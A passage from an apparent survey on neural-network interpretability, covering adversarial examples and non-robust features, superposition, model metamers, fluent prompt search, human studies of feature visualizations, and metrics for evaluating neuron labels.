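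The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who constructed adversarial examples that carry no such information. The method changes an image so as to reduce

L(f, x, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true class),

where L measures how badly a network's output fits a class, f is the network under attack, and the fᵢ are ten other networks trained for the same task. The change has to fool f while the others still answer correctly, which rules out patterns that they have all learned. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, using "the next class" as the fixed rule. The results below are for changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel.

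| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network gives test images their true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network gives test images the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

With these constructed examples, the new network learned almost only what people see in the pictures. Even with the standard attack, its predictions followed the visible content more often than the perturbations. When Nakkiran limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, they followed the perturbations more often, by 33.2% to 27.3%. Networks can therefore learn from non-robust features, but how much they rely on these rather than on visible features depends on the details of the attack.

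A network can also be vulnerable to small input changes when the data contains no non-robust features. Nakkiran made images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white and gave 10% of them the wrong label. Changes as large as 0.9 per pixel should not confuse these two classes. But after a network had learned 10,000 such images nearly perfectly, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping the training early produced a robust network, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

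Engstrom and colleagues accept all this and say they never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. They add that the constructed examples don't transfer to new networks and that new networks learn nothing from them, which strengthens the link between transfer and real information. They also welcome other commentators' finding that models can learn to classify images from their high-frequency part alone. Some high-frequency noise in visualizations comes from the way networks skip and pool pixels, but this finding shows that penalizing fine detail can also remove real information.

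A visualization that looks like static could show a useful pattern, a quirk of one network, or both. Feeding the image into other networks trained on similar data is a rough test, since one network's quirk should have little effect on the others.

### Features that share directions

More recent work looks for the cause of the brittleness in how networks store features. A layer often has to represent more features than it has dimensions. A ResNet-18, for instance, reads off 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers. The directions of the features cannot then all be at right angles, an arrangement known as superposition. If vⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ its strength, the network's reading of the feature is

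aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features and is called interference. Suppose that 50 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. If an ordinary image contains three of them at full strength, they add only 0.3 to the reading. An attacker who raises all 50 by just 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if feature j itself were fully present.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this account on small networks in which they controlled the overlaps. The attacks they found by gradient search pointed close to the directions predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Attacks also transferred between networks with similar overlaps. Only 5% transferred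 when the evidence for different classes occurred independently and each network arranged its features differently. The rate rose to 98% when the classes' evidence tended to occur together in a fixed order and the arrangements were nearly identical.

The pattern is weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues squeezed the activations of a vision transformer through a narrow layer just before the output. With only two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the eight classes it was not aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89, but the network classified only 59% of ordinary images correctly. With five dimensions, accuracy rose to 87% and the correlation fell to 0.59. With ten, the correlation was only 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary.

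Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples. In small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and training against adversarial examples reduced both. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-size network, so their evidence from a ResNet18 is indirect. Adversarial images activated an average of 351 sparse autoencoder features in the last stage, compared with 126 for clean images, as expected if attacks work by slightly changing many features at once. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that the formula for the attack does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

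This work revises the original account without overturning it. For Ilyas and colleagues, non-robustness is a property of a pattern in the data, whereas for Stevinson and colleagues the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which directions it shares. Gorton and Lewis think that superposition can also explain the relabelling result, because the perturbations combine parts of the network that are useful in themselves, but their experiments do not test this. Under the formula that Stevinson and colleagues derive for small networks, the best attack always adds some evidence for the target class, along with changes to unrelated classes. A new network could learn from that evidence, which is consistent with Gorton and Lewis's explanation.

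The two accounts imply different things about noisy visualizations. The noise might show an alien feature, one that matches no concept people readily recognize or name, or it might be a blend of many faint features, each of which would make sense if separated from the rest. If it is a blend, splitting the activations with a sparse autoencoder before searching for images might help more than a stronger prior would, but splitting will not make an alien feature look familiar.

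### Model metamers

Besides reacting to differences people cannot see, networks ignore some that are obvious to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied this by making model metamers, inputs that a network treats as equivalent to a natural one. If h(x) is the list of activations at some stage of the network and x₀ is a photograph, a metamer is an image x with

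h(x) ≈ h(x₀).

A network stage that recorded only the average brightness of each pair of pixels could not tell a black pixel beside a white one from two grey ones. To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues started from random noise and used gradient descent to bring its activations at one stage as close as possible to those of a photograph. They used no regularizer, because favoring natural images would hide the differences they wanted to find. Later stages receive only what the matched stage passes on, so their activations match too, and the network gives the metamer the same class as the photograph. Earlier stages can respond quite differently to the two images.

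They kept only metamers whose activations matched the original's far better than those of two random photographs match each other, and which the network put in the same class as the original. People then sorted the metamers and ordinary photographs into 16 categories. The study covered ten image networks, five of them trained on especially large collections. For every network, people recognized metamers from early stages, which still looked much like the original photograph, but recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to guessing at the end. Many late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no consistent pattern. The result was the same for two networks that recognize spoken words. Listeners had to pick the word out of 793, and metamers from the late stages sounded like noise to them.

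Training with labels does not explain why the metamers were unrecognizable, since networks trained without labels produced equally unrecognizable ones at their final layers. Image networks' tendency to rely on texture more than shape does not explain it either, because training that reduces this tendency made no difference.

Other networks also could not recognize metamers generated from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet50. In general, the metamers that people recognized were also the ones that other networks recognized. Standard adversarial examples, by contrast, often fool other networks too. The noise in a metamer mostly reflects what one network ignores and is not evidence of a hidden pattern in the data.

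Metamers also show how much a natural-looking explanation can depend on its prior. A photograph of a cat and an image that looks like static can produce the same activations, and a method with a strong prior will show the cat. The cat does produce those activations, but a viewer may wrongly conclude that the network needs everything that makes the image look like a cat. Comparing activations, as Geirhos and colleagues did with visualizations, cannot reveal this mistake, because from the matched stage onwards the static-like metamer would pass their check about as well as the photograph.

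### Changing the network instead of the explanation

Ilyas and colleagues argue that, as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful. Their remedy is to build human preferences into the training. Robust training looks for the network weights that minimize

E[max L(f, x + δ, y)],

the average loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each image. Unconstrained searches on networks trained this way produce recognizable objects, so the pictures need no strong prior.

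Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as a prior on the features a network learns, and they work out its effect in a simplified case where each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. The network learns the correct class averages but behaves as if each measurement varied more than it does. In place of the true variance σ² it uses

σ²/2 + c + √(cσ² + σ⁴/4),

where c is zero for ordinary training and grows with the size of the changes the attacker can make. The weight of each measurement is its class average divided by this variance. In the cat and dog example, setting c to 0.1 gives the following results.

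| | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the shape | 1 | 0.84 |
| Weight of the faint texture | 40 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 86% |
| Accuracy after the worst change of 0.2 | 9% | 79% |

An unconstrained search for an image that produces a strong "cat" response follows these weights. On the ordinary classifier, the search changes almost only the texture, and the result looks like noise. On the robust classifier, it changes shape and texture equally. The robust classifier's image is easier to read and still faithful, because no regularizer has removed anything from it.

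The explanation is faithful only to the robust classifier. Someone who used it to explain the ordinary classifier would miss the measurement that counts for 40 times as much as the shape, which is a worse error than most regularizers make. Robust training therefore helps only if people are willing to use the robust network. In the example, doing so lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points. Robustness does not always reduce accuracy, since Ilyas and colleagues also describe a task in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. But Gorton and Lewis suspect a deeper trade-off if superposition is the main cause of vulnerability. Superposition lets a network store many more features than it has dimensions, and a robust network would have to give up some of them.

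Sparse autoencoders provide some evidence, independent of how pictures look, that robust networks are easier to describe. Gorton and Lewis trained these autoencoders on an ordinary ResNet18 and on three robust ones. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reproduced the robust networks' activations more accurately, and accuracy rose with the strength of the robust training. This is consistent with the idea that robust networks have fewer overlapping features to disentangle.

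The metamer experiments show that robust training helps but does not fully solve the problem. People recognized the metamers of robust networks much more often than those of ordinary ones. Training with random changes of the same size gave no such benefit. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search on an ordinary AlexNet helped, but less than robust training did. Metamers from the late layers of robust networks were still harder to recognize than photographs. The 16-way choice may also overstate how recognizable they are, since people can often guess the category of a badly distorted image.

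Among 25 robustly trained networks, robustness was also not significantly correlated with how recognizable the metamers were. Feather and colleagues then compared two equally robust modified versions of AlexNet. The version designed to reduce aliasing had far more recognizable metamers than the one whose first layers imitated the visual cortex. Robust training directly addresses only a network's sensitivity to small changes, so a network that resists every small change to a photograph can still respond the same way to a very different image.

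### Searching for fluent prompts

Text raises the same conflict between strong activation and naturalness. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a search cannot shift a token slightly along a gradient as it would a pixel. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, worked around this with an evolutionary search for prompts t that maximize

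s(t) − λ · H(t),

where s is the activation of a unit and H is the average surprise of a language model at each token, given the tokens before it. Fluent text has a low H.

The search keeps eight prompts of 12 tokens, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, it uses gradients to shortlist promising replacements for each token, makes 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token replaced, and picks the best prompt for each λ. The resulting prompts range from fluent to strongly activating, so the person interpreting the unit can see how much fluency is lost with each gain in activation.

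Thompson and colleagues got results like these when they searched for prompts that make the model Pythia-12B continue with "dog" but don't contain the word. Perplexity is another measure of surprise, equal to e^H, and is typically about 40 for 12 tokens of ordinary text.

| Prompt | Perplexity | Lead of "dog" over the next most likely token |
|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | 72 | −1.6 |
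| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 208 | 3.2 |
| A garbled string that begins with "canine reading Bh triv" | 18,840 | 4.6 |

The most fluent prompt does not make "dog" the most likely next word. For this output, most of the gain comes between the first prompt and the second, and the last step towards gibberish adds little.

One neuron in layer 10 responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The search found that it also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple", which would take a very large collection of text to find, and even more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example". These combinations resemble the images that mix clocks with cauliflowers, and suggest that the neuron detects several phrases separately, which a list of ordinary sentences would not reveal. Requiring strict fluency would tend to exclude both the misspelling and the combinations.

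A single search doesn't reliably show what activates the neuron. Across 60 searches from different starting points, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts produced weaker activations, which a reader who saw only the strongest prompts would miss. Thompson and colleagues also took their fluency prior from Pythia-12B, the network they were studying. They report that using larger models to judge fluency produced prompts that people found easier to understand.

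### Meaning in unnatural text

If networks can learn from images that look mislabelled, language models may also be able to read text that looks like gibberish. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested this. They started from a normal sentence S, shuffled its words, inserted exclamation marks, and then replaced tokens one at a time to find the string x that maximizes

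Σ log P(S | x),

the total log-probability, over two small language models, that the model recovers S when asked to translate x into normal language. For a sentence about a company's rising stock price, the result was a jumble of code fragments and foreign word pieces, with "price", "Inc." and "20%" scattered among them.

Duan and colleagues then gave such strings to five other models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, and asked questions about them in plain English. One set of questions was about invented things, so the models could not answer from memory. The other set was 100 simple arithmetic problems.

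| Average accuracy of the five models | Normal text | Shuffled words with exclamation marks | Unnatural text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about invented things | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Simple arithmetic problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The unnatural strings did much better than the shuffled sentences they started from. So the search had added something that helped models it had never used, even though the strings looked worse to people.

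Much of the meaning still came from ordinary words. When Duan and colleagues deleted one token at a time from an unnatural string, the tokens it shared with the normal sentence mostly had the largest effect on Llama-3-8B's activations, and the others had little. The search also produced much worse results when it had to avoid the original words. The activations for an unnatural string moved closer to those for the normal sentence once the model had read the question, which suggests that the question helps the model work out how the words belong together, much as a patient person might.

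Duan and colleagues also trained three models on 1,000 instructions rewritten as unnatural text, each paired with its normal answer. When GPT-4o compared the models' replies, these models won 47% to 52% of the time against models trained on the normal instructions, while models trained on random or empty instructions did much worse. Other benchmarks distinguished the versions less clearly. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.605 after training on either normal or unnatural instructions, but it scored 0.582 after training on empty ones, so the wording of the instructions can have mattered only a little for that model. Llama-3-70B scored 0.760 with normal instructions, 0.748 with unnatural ones and 0.631 with empty ones, which is better evidence that the model learned from the unnatural text.

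All of this is weaker evidence for alien features than the relabelling experiment. In the relabelled photographs, everything people could see pointed to the wrong class, so the useful information had to be elsewhere. In the unnatural strings, the readable words and the remaining tokens point to the same answer. A closer test would train a new model on strings whose readable words and remaining tokens point to different answers, then check which answer it learns.

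## What people can predict from synthetic and real images

A readable image lets a person describe what a unit seems to respond to, but it is weak evidence that the description is right. A strong prior produces clear pictures even when it fits the network poorly, and the people who rated diffusion-made images for clarity never had to show that their descriptions were correct. A more demanding test is whether someone who has seen an explanation can predict the unit's activation on new inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed such tests in 2017 and called them "forward simulation".

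Barez and colleagues define the benefit of an explanation as a difference between two probabilities:

utility = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

The second term matters because people can often guess well without an explanation, as they did in the MACO pilot.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to test whether people could predict how units inside an image network respond. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it as weakly as possible. Two new photographs appeared between the groups, one from each end of the channel's activation range over a set of 50,000. Participants picked the one they thought activated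 the channel more and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. They learned the right answer after each choice.

Ten people who were familiar with such networks did this for 45 channels spread over nine layers. Each time, they had synthetic reference images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, real photographs, or no reference images. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to the 50% expected from guessing without reference images. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. Photographs helped more in most layers, and even for channels that researchers had picked because their visualizations looked interpretable.

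A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. When participants saw a single strongly activating reference image, they were right 73% of the time if it was a photograph and about 65% if it was synthetic. When they saw all 18 reference images, they were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images, so adding photographs helped much more than adding synthetic images.

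Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline. Part of the photographs' success probably comes from the test images, which were also photographs from the extremes of the channel's range, so participants could compare photographs with photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations should mainly show how units behave on natural inputs. The synthetic images were also at a disadvantage because they activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, which made them less similar to the test images. But when the researchers stopped the search for synthetic images once they reached the photographs' activation level, the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognizable content.

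### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Supporters of synthetic images argue that a photograph mixes the cause of an activation with whatever else is in the scene. Suppose a unit responds to tennis balls, and every tennis ball in the photo collection appears with a dog. The most strongly activating photographs then all show dogs with balls. One viewer concludes that the unit detects dogs, and another that it detects tennis balls. A prediction test may or may not show who is right, depending on which pair of images it uses.

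| Test images | Viewer who thinks "dog" | Viewer who thinks "tennis ball" |
|---|---|---|
| A dog with a ball, and an empty street | Right | Right |
| A dog with a ball, and a dog without one | Has to guess | Right |
| A ball on its own, and a dog without one | Wrong | Right |

Choosing between the strongest and the weakest photograph is usually like the first row, so a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced a test closer to the third row, the hidden-square task that researchers later used for MACO and VITAL. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each partly covered by a square 40% as wide as the image. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least.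 Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. In the example that explained the task, the reference images showed birds and the photograph showed a bird and a dog, so the right answer was the copy in which the bird was still visible.

If synthetic images isolate causes better than photographs do, people who see them should score higher on this test. The researchers put 50 crowd workers in each of five groups and tested 18 units of InceptionV1. People who saw synthetic images were right 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch were right 66% to 67% of the time. People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers.

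Synthetic images improved accuracy by about seven points, and photographs helped nearly as much. Simple rules did almost as well without any reference images. Always choosing the copy in which the square covered less of the main object was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy in which it hid less contrast. Another 260 crowd workers did the earlier two-photograph task and showed the same pattern as before, scoring 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images, so the crowd workers were not the reason for the low scores.

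The covered photographs also limited what people could show they had learned. A large square may hide both the ball and the mouth that holds it, and people did better when the two squares had clearly different effects on the activation. Zimmermann and colleagues showed that one widely used kind of synthetic image gave people no measurable advantage over photographs at finding the part of a picture that matters, which does not rule out that synthetic images can sometimes reveal causes.

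### Do larger networks have clearer units?

Networks improved greatly after InceptionV1, and there were reasons to hope their units would become easier to understand. A larger network has more room to give each feature its own unit, and training on more data tends to make a network's decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether units had become easier to understand, using the two-photograph task on nine networks. The largest had 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

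More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. People were slightly less accurate on the two newest designs than on InceptionV1, the oldest. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every network tested with both. Synthetic images were much more useful for a robust ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, which fits the finding that robust networks give more recognizable images, but photographs still helped far more.

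### Automated tests and newer features

Human studies are slow and expensive. By the estimate in the 2023 study, testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. For each test photograph q, it computes

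D(q) = similarity to the strongly activating references − similarity to the weakly activating ones,

and it favours the photograph with the higher D. If one photograph has similarities of 0.7 and 0.4 and the other has 0.5 and 0.5, the values are 0.3 and 0, so the program favours the first. A unit's score is the average probability that the program gives to the right choice.

These scores correlated with human scores at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. For individual units, noise in the human data would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to pick units that people should find very easy or very hard, and tests with a new group of 236 people confirmed its predictions. They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units.

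The program compares how images look and never examines how the network computes anything. If that is enough to reproduce human scores this well, people may also succeed mainly by matching pictures. A high score would then show that the photographs that activate a unit most strongly look alike, which is useful to know but does not explain what causes the activation.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another weakness in the two-photograph task. They repeated it for two of the networks from 2023 but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. People should have scored 50% but scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could still see the weakly activating references, rule out the photograph that resembled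 them, and choose the other. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants had described the same strategy.

In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%. The ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and the vision transformer's is about 26 points above its own, so the vision transformer has the larger gain despite its lower score. Knowing what a unit does not respond to is part of understanding it, but this knowledge would not help a person choose between two inputs that both activate the unit to some degree.

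Colin and colleagues therefore removed the choice between two photographs. Participants studied a feature's MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps showing where in each photograph the feature was active. One task was to click on the place in a new photograph where the feature would be active. Let p be the share of the image with lower activation than the clicked spot, and m the same share for a spot of average activation. A click on a spot of above-average activation then scores

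0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m).

If m is 0.7 and p is 0.85, the score is 0.75. For weaker spots, a similar formula gives scores from 0.5 down to 0, so 0.5 always means chance. In the other task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. The analysis included 377 people.

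| Network | Clicking in the right place (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained with labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Medium, trained with labels | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are general-purpose networks about the same size as the medium one, and all did worse than it on both tasks. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were. This is direct evidence that feeling that one understands a feature is a poor guide to whether one does. Features that were active in small, well-defined regions were easier to understand. Colin and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and interpretability, unlike the 835-network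 analysis, but six networks are too few to rule one out. Since participants saw synthetic images and photographs together, the study cannot show which of the two helped them.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated test that requires predicting a feature's activations rather than only choosing between extremes. The test divides each photograph into 16 squares, and one model captions every square. A language model reads the captions and activations from five strongly activating photographs and writes an explanation of the feature. It then predicts the activation in every square of ten other photographs, five strongly activating and five random, from their captions. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

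The sparse autoencoders tested had average prediction scores ranging from 0.02 to 0.43, although all reconstructed about 89% to 99% of the variation in the original activations. Standard measures of interpretability, such as the similarity of a feature's top images, did not correlate strongly with the prediction score, and they mostly did not correlate with one another as theory would suggest. When 16 people attempted the same kind of task for two features, their scores correlated with the model's at 0.62. Because there were only 14 images, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.87.

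A score here can be low because the feature has no simple description, the explanation is bad, or the captions left out the visual detail that mattered. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, address a similar problem in language models. They measure how predictable a feature is without first writing an explanation, so a badly written one cannot make a coherent feature look incoherent.

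### What real examples leave out

Photographs that strongly activate a unit are easy to find, need no regularizer, and were at least as helpful as synthetic images in these experiments. They still show only part of what the unit responds to, and adding more photographs does not always reveal the rest.

Real photographs cannot always separate objects that occur together. If a collection has no tennis ball without a dog, researchers have to make the missing picture. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. They check whether a feature that seems to match the attribute responds selectively and in the expected direction when the attribute changes. For the tennis-ball unit, such a pair would show the same dog with and without the ball. They found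 that giving a sparse autoencoder more features can make its features do worse on this check. The pairs cover only attributes that people have named, so the method cannot separate a ball from a pattern nobody has named that always comes with it.

Top examples also show only the extreme end of a unit's range. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same reference images but chose less extreme test photographs for two networks. Even at the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic images. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict at other activation levels.

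The researchers considered whether this test was unfair, since the photographs that activated the unit less strongly might do so for a different reason. They found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, and concluded that all the photographs probably activated the unit for the same reason. But a smooth distribution can still mix several triggers. One ResNet-50 channel responds strongly to snow and more weakly to dog-like animals, so the middle of the range may need its own examples. Showing photographs from several levels of activation would be an easy improvement.

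A finite collection also omits rare triggers. If something occurs in one photograph in a million, a random collection of 50,000 has only about a 5% chance of containing it:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^50,000 ≈ 0.05.

A trigger that occurs in one photograph in a thousand would appear about 50 times. If it activated the unit more than anything else did, all nine top examples would contain it. The best remaining argument for synthetic inputs is that a search can find triggers too rare for a collection of ordinary size, as it did with the misspelling "exmaple" in the language model.

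### What prediction tests miss

A prediction test can reveal an error in an explanation only on inputs where the error changes the prediction. The unit in the earlier example responds to grass and three times as strongly to fine stripes, so "grass" is an incomplete explanation and "grass and, more strongly, fine stripes" is the correct one. If a share π of the test photographs contains stripes, the two explanations can disagree in at most a share 2π of the trials with two photographs. When π is zero, they get the same score, and a viewer might well prefer the shorter one. Omitting every non-natural trigger therefore doesn't lower an explanation's score in a test made up of natural photographs.

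The test can also miss frequent patterns. If a unit responds to a faint pattern that lies on top of fur in most photographs, a person who thinks the unit detects fur will predict its activations well. Covering the fur with a square will not reveal the mistake, because the square also hides the pattern. Only an input that separates the fur from the pattern would reveal it, such as a photograph of fur with the pattern removed.

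All the human studies described here used photographs as test images, some of them partly covered. Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2021 that covering part of a photograph hardly changed the network's behaviour. For 97.8% of the images, the network's five most likely labels for the covered and uncovered versions overlapped. Using photographs makes the results more relevant to ordinary use, but the studies did not test whether people could anticipate an adversarial example or a strange optimized image. Searches for planted flaws, in which researchers know the trigger beforehand, come closer to testing that.

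Adding synthetic test images would not settle the matter by itself, because someone would have to decide which ones to add and how many. If synthetic images made up most of the test, synthetic references would probably gain the advantage of matching like with like that photographs had in 2020. The overall score is

Σ P(x) · (probability of a correct prediction on x),

where P(x) is how often the test includes the input x. This P is a prior in the same sense as the one behind a regularizer. A test made only of photographs assumes that nothing else matters, which is reasonable for someone sorting holiday pictures but not for someone whose system an attacker may try to fool.

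The choice of test inputs will matter more if researchers train networks to do well on such tests, as Zimmermann and colleagues propose doing with their automated score. This training would reward units that respond most strongly to photographs that look alike, but it would not discourage a unit from also responding to patterns that appear in none of the photographs.

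## Short verbal labels and concepts without names

Someone looking at a picture has to work out which part of it matters. A verbal label, such as "legal language", makes this explicit, and a program can check it against thousands of inputs. But whoever writes the label has usually seen only a unit's strongest examples and can use only concepts that already have words.

### How a unit gets its label

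Researchers usually label a unit of a language model in three steps. They run a large collection of text through the model and pick out the passages that activate the unit most. They ask a person or another language model to describe what these passages have in common. Then they score the description by how well it predicts the unit's activations on other passages.

Bills and others automated the whole process in 2023. A language model reads the description and predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. This takes a lot of compute, so Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used two tests that need less. In "detection", a model uses the description to pick out the passages that contain activating tokens. In "fuzzing", the model judges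 whether the marked tokens in each passage are the ones that activate the unit.

A label can fit all the strongest examples and still miss most of a unit's activity. Suppose a unit responds to text that states conditions and exceptions, using phrases like "unless" and "provided that". Contracts use these phrases often, so the 25 strongest passages in a collection of 10,000 are all legal, and the describer writes "legal language". The unit also responds, less strongly, to board-game rules, recipes and software manuals.

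| | Legal | Not legal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Unit inactive | 20 | 9,480 | 9,500 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

The label fits only 100 of the 500 passages that activate the unit. For 95.8% of all passages, it still correctly predicts whether the unit is active, because the unit is usually inactive and most passages are not legal text. A label that fitted no passages would be right 95% of the time.

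### Which scores can catch a bad label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 19 existing ways of evaluating labels into one mathematical form. Each compares a list of activations with a list that records which inputs fit the label. Three of the simplest measures are

recall = share of the activating inputs that fit the label,

precision = share of the inputs fitting the label that activate the unit,

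overlap = inputs that do both ÷ inputs that do at least one.

| Label | Passages it fits | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal language" | 120 | 20% | 83% | 19% |
| "Conditions and exceptions" | 500 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Formal writing" | 2,000 | 100% | 25% | 25% |

Recall is as high for a label that is too broad as for the correct one, and precision tends to be higher for labels that are too narrow. Labels are commonly checked by asking people whether they fit the strongest examples. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, and only over the strongest examples rather than all the active ones. All three labels in the table would get a perfect score on this test.

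Each of 18 measures went through two sanity checks. The first removes a correct label from a random half of the inputs it fits, making the label too narrow. The second adds the label to random other inputs until twice as many have it, making it too broad. A good measure should give the damaged label a lower score. The first two columns below show how often the score fell, averaged over real units of vision and language models. The last column shows how well each measure ranked correct labels above wrong ones for units with known functions, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.

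| Measure | Falls when too narrow | Falls when too broad | Ranking of known units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, half the sample from the strongest inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed both checks, including correlation and overlap. AUC here is the chance that a random activating input fits the label better than a random non-activating one. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the two-photograph task from the human studies closely related to AUC, so that task probably also fails to penalize explanations that are too broad.

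Most of the failures come from rare features. If a unit is active on one input in a thousand, a label that fits two in a thousand adds only one error per thousand inputs, and many measures barely change. Sampling heavily from the strongest inputs saves money but makes the problem worse. In a sample of the 25 strongest passages and 25 random ones, the label "legal language" would be wrong about roughly one passage in 50.

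A measure can pass both checks and still miss this mistake. The first check removes labels at random, from strong and weak activations alike, whereas "legal language" is missing only from the weaker ones. Overlap passed, but it requires a threshold for counting the unit as active. If only the 25 strongest passages count, "legal language" has an overlap of 25/120, or 21%, so it scores higher than the correct label, which has 25/500, or 5%. Correlation needs no threshold, which may be part of why it ranked the known units best.

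### A current method for vision models

The choice of measure affects how good the newest labelling methods look. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, label units of image networks by letting a language model guess repeatedly. The search starts with a scoreboard of ten class names from ImageNet, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. In each of ten rounds,

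1. a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new label;
2. an image generator makes five pictures of it, with varied angles and lighting;
3. the network under study processes the pictures, and the unit's average activation becomes the label's score.

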